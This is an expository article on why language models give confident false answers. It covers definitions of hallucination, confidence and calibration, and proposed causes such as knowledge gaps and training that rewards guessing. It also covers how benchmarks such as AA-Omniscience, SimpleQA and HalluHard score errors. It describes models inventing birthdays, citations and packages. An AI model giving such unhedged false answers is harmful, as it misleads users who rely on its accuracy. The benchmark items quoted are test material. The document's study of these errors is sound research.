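# When Language Models Give Confident False Answers: The Evidence on Knowledge Gaps, Ambiguous Context and Reconstruction from Memory

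## What counts as a confident false answer

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a prompt by extending it with likely text. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Much of its output is correct, but some is false, and the false parts often read exactly like the true ones. Researchers call such false output hallucination, though they disagree about how broadly to apply the term and why the errors occur.

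*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

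The model may have produced those dates because the birthday never appeared in its training text, or because it did appear and the model learned something about it that this question failed to elicit. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking for only a date leaves little room to express doubt. We can't distinguish these explanations from the three replies alone.

### How the text comes about

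A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model selects each token. At zero, the model always selects the most probable token, and above zero the same prompt can yield different answers.

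A model can draw a fact from its parameters or from its prompt. The parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody can read a fact directly from them as they could from a table. The prompt may contain the fact because the user pasted in a document or a search tool added its results. A closed-book question comes without such material, so the model must answer from its parameters alone.

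A language model can write a fluent sentence without any check on whether it is true. Good grammar comes from patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but a particular birthday may appear in only one sentence or in none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling and closing brackets, where errors disappear as models grow, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern can predict. After the words "was born on", a model will almost certainly give a date, but the choice of date can be much less certain, and the answer doesn't show how probable it was. Training produces fluent wording whether or not the model has learned the fact, so fluency is almost no evidence that an answer is true.

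### False to what?

Whether an answer is false depends on what it is checked against. Early work on hallucination mostly studied tasks that come with a source, such as summarising an article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. It distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

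Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, a news text reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, the same text discusses COVID-19 vaccines without mentioning China, but the summary states that China has begun clinical trials. That addition may well be true, so a hallucination in their sense isn't always false. They accept this and note that such additions can make a summary more informative.

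An answer can also be correct about the world but depart from the text in the prompt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The paper treats hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, so researchers must state which world they mean.

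The meaning of "extrinsic hallucination" changes when there is no source text. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term for output that is wrong about the real world. Ji and colleagues would therefore call a true addition that the source doesn't support an extrinsic hallucination, while Yona and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination. For closed-book questions, the only workable standard is factuality, or whether the answer is true. When the prompt supplies the evidence, faithfulness to that evidence matters too.

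Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, record a broad definition that covers any false information a model outputs. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want a strict definition that covers only confident wrong answers. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

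A reply such as "possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" is a hallucination on the broad definition but not on the strict one. It is also not quite an abstention, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. OpenAI sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining, so a hedged wrong guess counts as an error, while Kim and colleagues group hedged guesses with abstentions. They also label each question based on replies to many rephrasings of it, so even an unhedged wrong first reply counts as expressed uncertainty if one rephrasing produces "I don't know" and none produces the right answer.

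Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination" because a model perceives nothing. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. That term also has more than one meaning. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that no rephrasing corrects, whereas *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to arbitrary answers that change from one sample to the next. The three birthdays a model gave for Kalai could fit both definitions, but the same wrong date given every time could fit only the first.

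### Confident in what sense?

"Confident" may describe how an answer is worded, the probability the model assigned to its tokens, or how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked again. Kim and colleagues use the first sense and call any reply confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty. Yona and colleagues use the third sense, in which a model's "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer again.

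The birthday replies suggest that a model can word an answer confidently without assigning it a high probability. Each reply was a bare date with no hedge, and all three dates were different. Kalai and colleagues do not report token probabilities for these replies, but if one date had held 90% of the probability, three draws would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time.

A model can also give the same answer every time without assigning a high probability to any one wording. For example, it might answer a question about a band with "Oasis", "It was Oasis" or "The band was Oasis", each a third of the time. Many researchers therefore group sampled answers by meaning before they measure agreement.

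A model can give an answer consistently or with high certainty and still be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers that models gave at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples for each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 matched the first answer in meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples fell sharply. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found high-certainty errors even on questions that the same models had answered correctly and consistently in a plainer prompt. In the settings they plot, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers passed their threshold for certainty. The models were small and open, and the researchers had picked prompts that tended to bring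 out such errors, so those shares don't indicate how common the errors are in ordinary use. The results do show that a model can assign high probability to a false answer even when it can produce the right one.

Token probability also depends on the prompt, so a claim that a model was "90% sure" of a falsehood is incomplete without the prompt used. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced the answers.

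Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) did this with five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which they got between 16% and 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. On easier tests, stated confidence was not reliably worse than the token probabilities, so the gap is specific to hard questions rather than a fixed trait of these models.

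Researchers usually judge such scores by calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, then hedging words, and finally stated numbers. Given what Kim and Kang found about prompts, that order may change under a different protocol. How certain the wording seems also depends partly on the reader, since Japanese annotators judged strongly worded answers to be less certain than annotators in the other languages did.

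A calibrated model can still make confident errors. If it gives a thousand answers at 90% confidence, about a hundred of them will be wrong. Yona and colleagues also point out that a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

A confident false answer is a wrong answer that the model gave without hedging or assigned a high probability. The wrong birthdays in the Kalai example meet the first criterion but probably not the second.

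### One wrong answer, three possible faults

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) consider a model that cannot name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If the question instead asked how many letters are in the band's name, a model might wrongly answer "four".

The same wrong answer, "four", can come from a knowledge gap, a recall failure or a reasoning failure. In a knowledge gap, the model's parameters store no link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, so the model picks another band, such as Pulp, and counts its letters correctly. In a recall failure, the link is stored and the model can say where Oasis first played, but it picks Pulp again when it has to get from the club to the band. Calderon and colleagues cite this one-way pattern, which researchers call the reversal curse. In a reasoning failure, the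 model can name and spell Oasis but miscounts its letters.

We can tell these cases apart only by testing the model further. We can ask it where Oasis played first, give it the opening of an encyclopedia passage to complete, or ask how many letters "Oasis" has. Models do sometimes miscount letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates thinking (working text before the answer), spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

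A knowledge gap is the hardest of these to establish, because the evidence for it is that every test failed to recover the fact. Kim and colleagues test whether any rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting recovers the correct answer, and they acknowledge that adding more variants can reveal a stored fact but can never show that one is absent. Their test can also credit a model with a fact it lacks, because a single correct reply counts as access and random guessing would pass on a yes-or-no question. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the gradable replies to be correct, which screens out most lucky guesses. They also switch thinking off when they test for storage, since a model may work out an answer that it never stored.

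### The proposed conditions as hypotheses

Confident false answers are often attributed to an ambiguous prompt, a fact the model lacks, or a task that requires the model to reconstruct details it only partly remembers. If ambiguity caused the error, supplying the missing context should correct the answer without any change to the model. If the model lacks the fact, clearer wording should not help, and errors should be concentrated on facts that appear rarely or never in the training text. If the model is reconstructing something specific from partial memory, such as a citation or quotation, the answer should be broadly right but wrong in the details.

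It is hard to tell whether a near miss comes from partial memory or from a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. All three titles were wrong, and the years given were 2002, 2005 and 2007. Partial memory would produce a near miss like 2002, but so could a fair guess about a computer scientist of Kalai's generation.

The three conditions do not cover every case. The question about "DEEPSEEK", for example, was clear and did not require recall from memory. One case can also meet several conditions, because ambiguity comes from the prompt, a knowledge gap from the model, and reconstruction from the task. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT noted that the letters can mean different things, then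 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters are ambiguous without context, and the models may also not have known any real expansion, such as the Production Guild of Great Britain. Telling them that PGGB is a British trade body would remove the ambiguity but would not give them the name.

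## What Ji et al. (2023) and later surveys report

Ji and colleagues first posted their survey of earlier research in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it in a journal in 2023. It reviews work on programs that summarise articles, hold conversations, answer questions, put tables into words, translate, and describe images. Most of these programs had learned a single task from pairs of texts. Each pair had a source and a reference, which is the output a person would want for that source.

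Ji et al. (2023) collected and sorted other researchers' results and ran no experiments on when models make things up. The evidence for each cause they list therefore has to come from the study they cite for it.

### Causes in the training data

The main cause Ji et al. find in the data is a mismatch between source and reference. Their example is WIKIBIO, a dataset for training programs to write short biographies, which uses the infobox of a Wikipedia page as the source and the page's first sentence as the reference. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of those first sentences contain information missing from the infobox. For example, the sentence might mention a footballer's club when the infobox gives only the player's name and birth date. A program trained on many such pairs may learn that a biography should mention a club, and supply one even when the infobox lists none.

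The 62% describes the dataset, not the output of any program trained on it, and Ji and colleagues conclude only that such a mismatch can lead to hallucination. They also cite evidence that mismatch can't be the only cause. Parikh and colleagues had annotators remove unsupported phrases from reference sentences, and found that programs still hallucinated when very little mismatch remained.

Duplicated text causes a different problem, because the model remembers too much rather than too little. Lee and colleagues showed that repeated passages in the training text make a model more likely to reproduce phrases it has memorised. Ji and colleagues count even exact recall as hallucination if the source doesn't contain the recalled text. They cite Carlini and colleagues, who prompted language models to reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training text.

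In some tasks, such as chat, the mismatch is unavoidable. A good chat partner adds opinions and facts that nobody supplied, so training conversations contain a lot of unsupported material. Ji et al. (2023) report that this inevitably leads to extrinsic hallucinations.

### Causes in training and generation

Many of the programs in the survey used an encoder to turn the source into numbers and a decoder to write the output from them. An encoder that has learned wrong correlations can misrepresent the source, and a decoder can draw on the wrong part of the source and mix up two similar entities. In one example, a program received a passage naming the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal and produced a reply saying it liked "Roger Nadal" the most. Both names were in the input, so the error need not have involved memory, even though it looks like a half-remembered name.

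The way the decoder picks tokens matters too. Top-k sampling draws each token at random from the k most probable candidates, which makes the text more varied. Dziri and colleagues found that this kind of sampling was positively correlated with hallucination. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the added randomness makes unexpected content more likely.

Random sampling may explain some errors. If the right token has a probability of 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.2 and 0.1, a decoder that always takes the most likely token will be right every time, while one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong 30% of the time. But if a wrong token has the 0.7 probability, always taking the most likely token guarantees an error. Random sampling can't explain the wrong answers that Tan and colleagues collected, because the models gave them at temperature zero, where the decoder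 always takes the most likely token.

Another cause on the list is exposure bias, a difference between how a decoder trains and how it works afterwards:

training: p(wₜ | correct text so far, source)

use: p(wₜ | the model's own text so far, source)

During training, the decoder always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Ji and colleagues report that this mismatch, called exposure bias, can make long outputs increasingly inaccurate as they continue. Exposure bias may explain how one error leads to others, but it doesn't explain the first error.

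Finally, Longpre and colleagues found that large pre-trained models prioritize facts stored in their parameters over facts in the input. Ji and colleagues call this parametric knowledge bias. The model departs from its source because it has stored something else, which is almost the reverse of a knowledge gap.

### What the early measures could detect

Ji and colleagues also classify the methods for measuring hallucination, which limit what the studies could show about its causes. Standard scores for writing quality mostly count words shared with a reference text, and they were not enough to detect hallucination. The best summarisation systems of the time scored well, yet Falke and colleagues found hallucinated content in 25% of the systems' summaries.

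The simplest hallucination measures count matching words, but compare the output with the source as well as the reference. These measures fail when the output paraphrases. A second family uses another trained model to check the output. Some of these models extract facts in a fixed form, so that "Brad Pitt was born in 1961" becomes (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961), which contradicts a reference that gives 1963. Others generate questions from the output, answer them from both the output and the source, and compare the answers. A third type tests whether the source logically entails the output.

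One method in this family compares two language models, one trained only on reference texts and the other on sources and references together. It labels a token as hallucinated if

−log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) < −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, source)

One automatic measure of hallucination is the share of tokens in the output that are easier to predict without the source than with it. Because every automatic measure makes errors, researchers also relied heavily on people, who rated each output or compared it with others.

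These measures compare an output with a text, so a model that never learned a fact would get the same score as one that learned it but failed to use it. They also mostly don't account for confidence, though the survey cites Xiao and Wang, who found that hallucination became more likely as a model's uncertainty about its next word rose, and that penalising uncertain words reduced it. Such errors are not confident if confidence means giving a high probability to the words produced.

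### Looking for the three conditions

This general account of causes does not include ambiguous prompts, missing facts and reconstruction from partial memory as a set of findings. The chapters on particular tasks come closer, but only in scattered remarks.

Ji and colleagues come closest to discussing ambiguity when they mention the gap between an "ambiguous utterance" and the precise structured data that researchers might add to help a program interpret it. They present this gap as a difficulty with one remedy and do not measure how ambiguity affects errors. Their chapter on question answering is more useful. A system that answers from retrieved documents may receive several that contradict each other, which leaves the evidence unclear even when the question is clear. They conclude that hallucination is common in such answers. They also note that a dialogue system may give different names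 in reply to "What is your name?" and "May I ask your name?", but neither question is ambiguous, so the example shows sensitivity to wording.

In these surveys, the examples of missing knowledge are mainly cases of missing input. A retrieval system may fetch irrelevant documents, which leaves the model without the evidence it needs. In a visual example, someone asks a model what is visible out of the window in a picture. The picture doesn't show enough to answer the question, but the model answers "A parking lot", which would suit the scene. Early neural translation systems also sacrificed accuracy for fluency, especially on kinds of text that they had not trained on. Researchers did not check in any of these cases whether the model had stored a particular fact.

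The same chapters also describe false answers that come from misconceptions in the training text. Lin and colleagues tested language models on 817 questions and found that larger models tended to repeat more of the falsehoods common on the web, because they had learned that text better. These errors differ from knowledge gaps and failures of recall because the model can accurately recall what it learned and still be wrong.

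Reconstruction is the hardest of the three to find. The closest match is in work on image captions, where Biten and colleagues hypothesised that programs mention absent objects mainly because certain objects often appear together in the training images. They altered the training data to even out these pairings, and the programs then named fewer absent objects without any change to their design. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But adding an object that usually appears with others is not the same as rebuilding one particular original, such as a quotation, from partial memory. Ji and colleagues also note that "hallucination" first had a favourable meaning in computer vision, where researchers used it for deliberate reconstruction, such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image or filling in a missing region.

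In a section on large language models that they added later and updated in January 2024, Ji and colleagues discuss missing knowledge directly. They point out that no training set can contain all the world's knowledge, that models must learn to say "I don't know", and that there are degrees between knowing and not knowing near the edge of a model's knowledge. They present these points as a direction for future research.

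Two studies in that section address the causes more directly. One introduced MixAlign, a system that matches the conditions in a user's question to those in a knowledge base and asks the user to clarify when the match is uncertain. MixAlign reduced hallucination, as we would expect if unclear questions caused some of it, but it also rewrites questions automatically, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the user's clarification. In the other, researchers at Harvard compared how often a model generated correct answers with how often a classifier could tell true sentences from false ones using the model's intermediate activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The gap was 40%, which suggests that some stored information never reached the output. However, recognising a true sentence is easier than producing one, so failed recall may account for only part of the gap.

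The survey therefore supports the claims that irrelevant or contradictory documents lead to hallucinated answers and that more random sampling goes with more hallucination. It doesn't support the statement that Ji and colleagues found ambiguity, knowledge gaps and creative reconstruction to be the three triggers of confident false answers.

### How later surveys redrew the definitions

Chatbots answer questions on any subject, so their output does not always have a source text to be checked against. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey first posted in 2023, therefore defines hallucination by what the output conflicts with. Input-conflicting output departs from what the user supplied, context-conflicting output contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and fact-conflicting output disagrees with established knowledge or can't be verified by it. In the survey's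 example of a factual conflict, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, but his mother was Dulce of Barcelona.

The boundaries between types of hallucination are still unclear. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model answered "Eihei-ji", although the paragraphs did not mention it. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, but Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic, because the answer adds to the source without contradicting it. The case is also one of the few in these surveys where a model was directly observed answering when its prompt lacked the necessary information. A single reply can't show how often models do this.

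*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, uses a broader pair of categories. Factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify against them. Faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or that contradicts itself. An arithmetic slip can therefore count as a faithfulness hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), by Alansari and Luqman, gives an example for this category in which a model works out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50.

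Alansari and Luqman also keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but apply them to questions without a source. They call it an intrinsic error when a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, because this contradicts the known answer. Yona and colleagues would call the same error extrinsic.

HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang, Ji and colleagues published in 2025, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Intrinsic hallucination is still output that contradicts the input. The new definition of extrinsic hallucination suits closed-book questions, where the model's only source is its training data. It also separates hallucination from factual error, because a model that accurately repeats a misconception from its training data is wrong but has not hallucinated under this definition. The definition is hard to apply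 in practice because few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data.

### How the list of causes grew

The later surveys do name missing knowledge as a cause. Zhang and colleagues list four sources of hallucination: absent or false knowledge, the model's overestimation of its own abilities, training after the initial learning from text, and the way the model samples its output. On knowledge, they cite the Head-to-Tail benchmark, where models did poorly on facts about less popular people and things. They also cite Zheng, Huang and Chang, who separate recalling knowledge from reasoning with it and argue that a weakness in either can produce hallucination. This is close to the distinction between recall failure and reasoning failure, but Zhang and colleagues don't use it to sort the errors they review. They also put absent and false knowledge under one heading, although the two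 need different remedies.

Huang and colleagues trace knowledge gaps to facts that are rare in the training text, too recent to be in it, or restricted by copyright, and they list failed reasoning separately. Alansari and Luqman take from them an explanation based on later training, in which developers tune a model to give the definite answers people prefer. If some of those answers require facts the model never learned, the training may teach it to answer anyway. That could turn a knowledge gap into a confident false answer, whereas a gap alone could just as well produce "I don't know".

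Zhang and colleagues also describe a study in which models stuck to an early mistake and based further false claims on it, even when they could recognise the mistake as wrong. Exposure bias predicts that errors will accumulate, but this result adds that the model may have the knowledge it needs to correct them. A test that scored only the final answer would miss that knowledge.

Ambiguity is less well established as a cause in the later surveys. Zhang and colleagues discuss ambiguous answers, such as "The capital of a European country" in reply to a question about the capital of France, but class them as a separate problem from hallucination. Alansari and Luqman name ambiguous prompts as a cause, along with rare facts and weak reasoning. In their example, a model given the prompt "Explain recent breakthroughs in energy" might invent "quantum solar cells" developed by a Dr Sarah Lin in 2023.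 They first describe this as something that might happen, then write that the vague prompt led the model to invent the research. They report no model, no number of trials and no comparison with a more specific prompt.

The example is also weak because the prompt is broad rather than ambiguous, and a model could answer it truthfully with any real advance in energy. The wording would allow an invented answer, but it would not explain why the model gave one instead of a real advance. A more specific request, such as one for a 2023 paper on a particular type of solar cell, might even lead to more invention, because fewer true answers would fit.

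Alansari and Luqman also contrast hallucination with creativity, which they say is deliberate and need not sacrifice accuracy. They accept that there is a grey zone between the two. Their contrast separates a requested story from an unwanted falsehood, but it doesn't address a model that tries to reproduce a real citation and gets the title slightly wrong.

### Why agreement between surveys proves little

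By 2025, a reader could find something like all three conditions in a survey. Several surveys also agree on many of the other causes, but this agreement is not independent confirmation, because a survey that takes a cause from another adds no new experiments. Alansari and Luqman list exposure bias and random sampling, as Ji and colleagues did, but they cite that earlier survey repeatedly and also draw on Huang and colleagues.

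We also can't tell from the lists which cause produced a given error. The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit at least four entries in Alansari and Luqman's taxonomy. The fact is rare, the training objective rewards probable text whether or not it is true, later training may have favoured definite answers, and sampling picked the date. All four could have contributed, or the rarity of the fact could have been the main cause. Alansari and Luqman sort causes by the stage of development at which they arise, which helps a developer decide where to intervene but doesn't separate causes that act together on the same answer.

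*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds further types of error, such as confusion about dates and faulty code, and argues on theoretical grounds that any computable language model will inevitably hallucinate sometimes. Even if correct, that argument does not explain why a model got one question wrong and the next one right. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) again attributes factual gaps partly to incomplete training data, and notes that most detection methods check the output rather than diagnose what happened inside the model.

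A survey can show which effects researchers have reported, on which tasks and with what measures, and that nobody has tested a popular explanation. These surveys also list causes of false answers, but a list can't show what caused an individual answer, and none of them includes a way to check whether the model had stored the fact in question.

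## How rates of false answers are measured

Researchers measure how often a model gives false answers by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with rules for grading the replies. The simplest benchmarks ask closed-book questions with short answers. Even on these, the measured rate of false answers depends on how the researchers chose the questions, what they told the model about guessing, how they graded half-right replies, and which total they divided the errors by.

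### From a question to a grade

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created the questions for *AA-Omniscience* with a program running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The program took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources and turned them into questions with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded questions with more than one possible answer. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and discarded a question about how much the Bingham Canyon copper mine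 would produce at a certain copper price. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

The test prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second language model, the grader, compares the reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a source to be certain, the grader labels the reply not attempted.

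Hedged replies are harder to label. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it is not aware who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader is told to label the reply as not attempted. A guess hedged like this therefore counts as neither correct nor incorrect, whether or not it is right.

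### From grades to rates

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and let N be their total. The main measures are:

accuracy = c / N

error rate = i / N

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

conditional error rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The conditional error rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

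These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models, using only three labels: right, wrong and abstained. The table below gives every measure for both models. It includes two older measures, accuracy on attempted questions and the F-score, which combines accuracy on attempted questions with overall accuracy.

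| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | i / N | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i) | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | 30% | 24% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −4 | −51 |
| Conditional error rate | i / (i + a) | 33% | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives many more wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show the extra errors because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

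The size of the penalty for a wrong answer is a matter of judgment. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ, so o4-mini is ahead only if λ is below about 0.04. The net score sets λ at 1, which means that a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use 0.5. With that penalty, the same answers would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 9 rather than −4.

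A model that refused every question would have an accuracy of zero, but it would also give no wrong answers and have a net score of zero. When AA-Omniscience launched, such a model would have ranked fourth out of 36, because only three real models scored above zero. The highest abstention rate of any real model was 58%.

### Current scores

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark as v1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores on the two versions.

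By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 9%. Its conditional error rate is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%, though the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded.

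The 57% figure is the share of false answers among the questions that the model either answered falsely or declined to answer. It doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are false, since the model gets 79% right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the measure as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts. Taken literally, that share would always be 100%, because it leaves out the questions the model declined to answer.

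Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a conditional error rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, and fewer if it got many right. Its accuracy is at most about 66%, because a higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gives many more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also at least 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

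The two conditional rates are also calculated on different questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate covers only the 21% of questions that it didn't get right, while Gemini 4 Carbon's covers at least a third of the set. The questions that a more knowledgeable model doesn't get right may be those where it is hardest for the model to recognise that it doesn't know the answer. A higher conditional rate therefore doesn't prove that a model would be worse at judging what it knows if both models were compared on the same questions.

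A low conditional rate does not make a model reliable either. LFM3-1.7B, which appears from its name to have only 1.7 billion parameters, has a conditional rate of 8%, the third lowest on the leaderboard. On the original version, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a conditional rate of 26% but an accuracy of only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right.

A leaderboard score may also combine answers from more than one model. The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 is labeled "Default Fallback". Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of the benchmark's questions to Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, some of the right and wrong answers in its score came from a different model.

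### Long answers, documents and conversations

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single label would lose most of the information. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, meaning statements small enough to check one at a time. It then computes factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims checked

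SAFE, a method from 2024, uses a language model with a search engine to check answers. As *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model extracts the claims from an answer, runs up to five Google searches for each, and decides whether the short snippets returned support the claim. This works well for facts in an encyclopedia, but less well for a detail in a table or footnote, because the snippets may not include it. The model being tested can also raise its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, by making fewer and safer claims.

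Fan and colleagues built a benchmark designed to stay hard even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

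The judge, also a language model, takes up to five claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if the citation gets the source's details wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one model gave a correct citation to the SimpleQA paper for the false claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA was designed to have answers that would not change. For programming questions, the judge instead flags a whole reply if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function.

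Without web search, GPT-5.2 with thinking had the lowest average error rate, at 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest rate of any setup, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. These averages combine the percentage of false claims in three subjects with the percentage of faulty replies in programming, so they are not strictly percentages of either claims or replies.

The rate also changed during a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, it rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new prompt included the whole conversation. In programming, where the follow-up questions tended to become narrower, the rate fell in later turns. A benchmark with only the opening questions would miss both changes.

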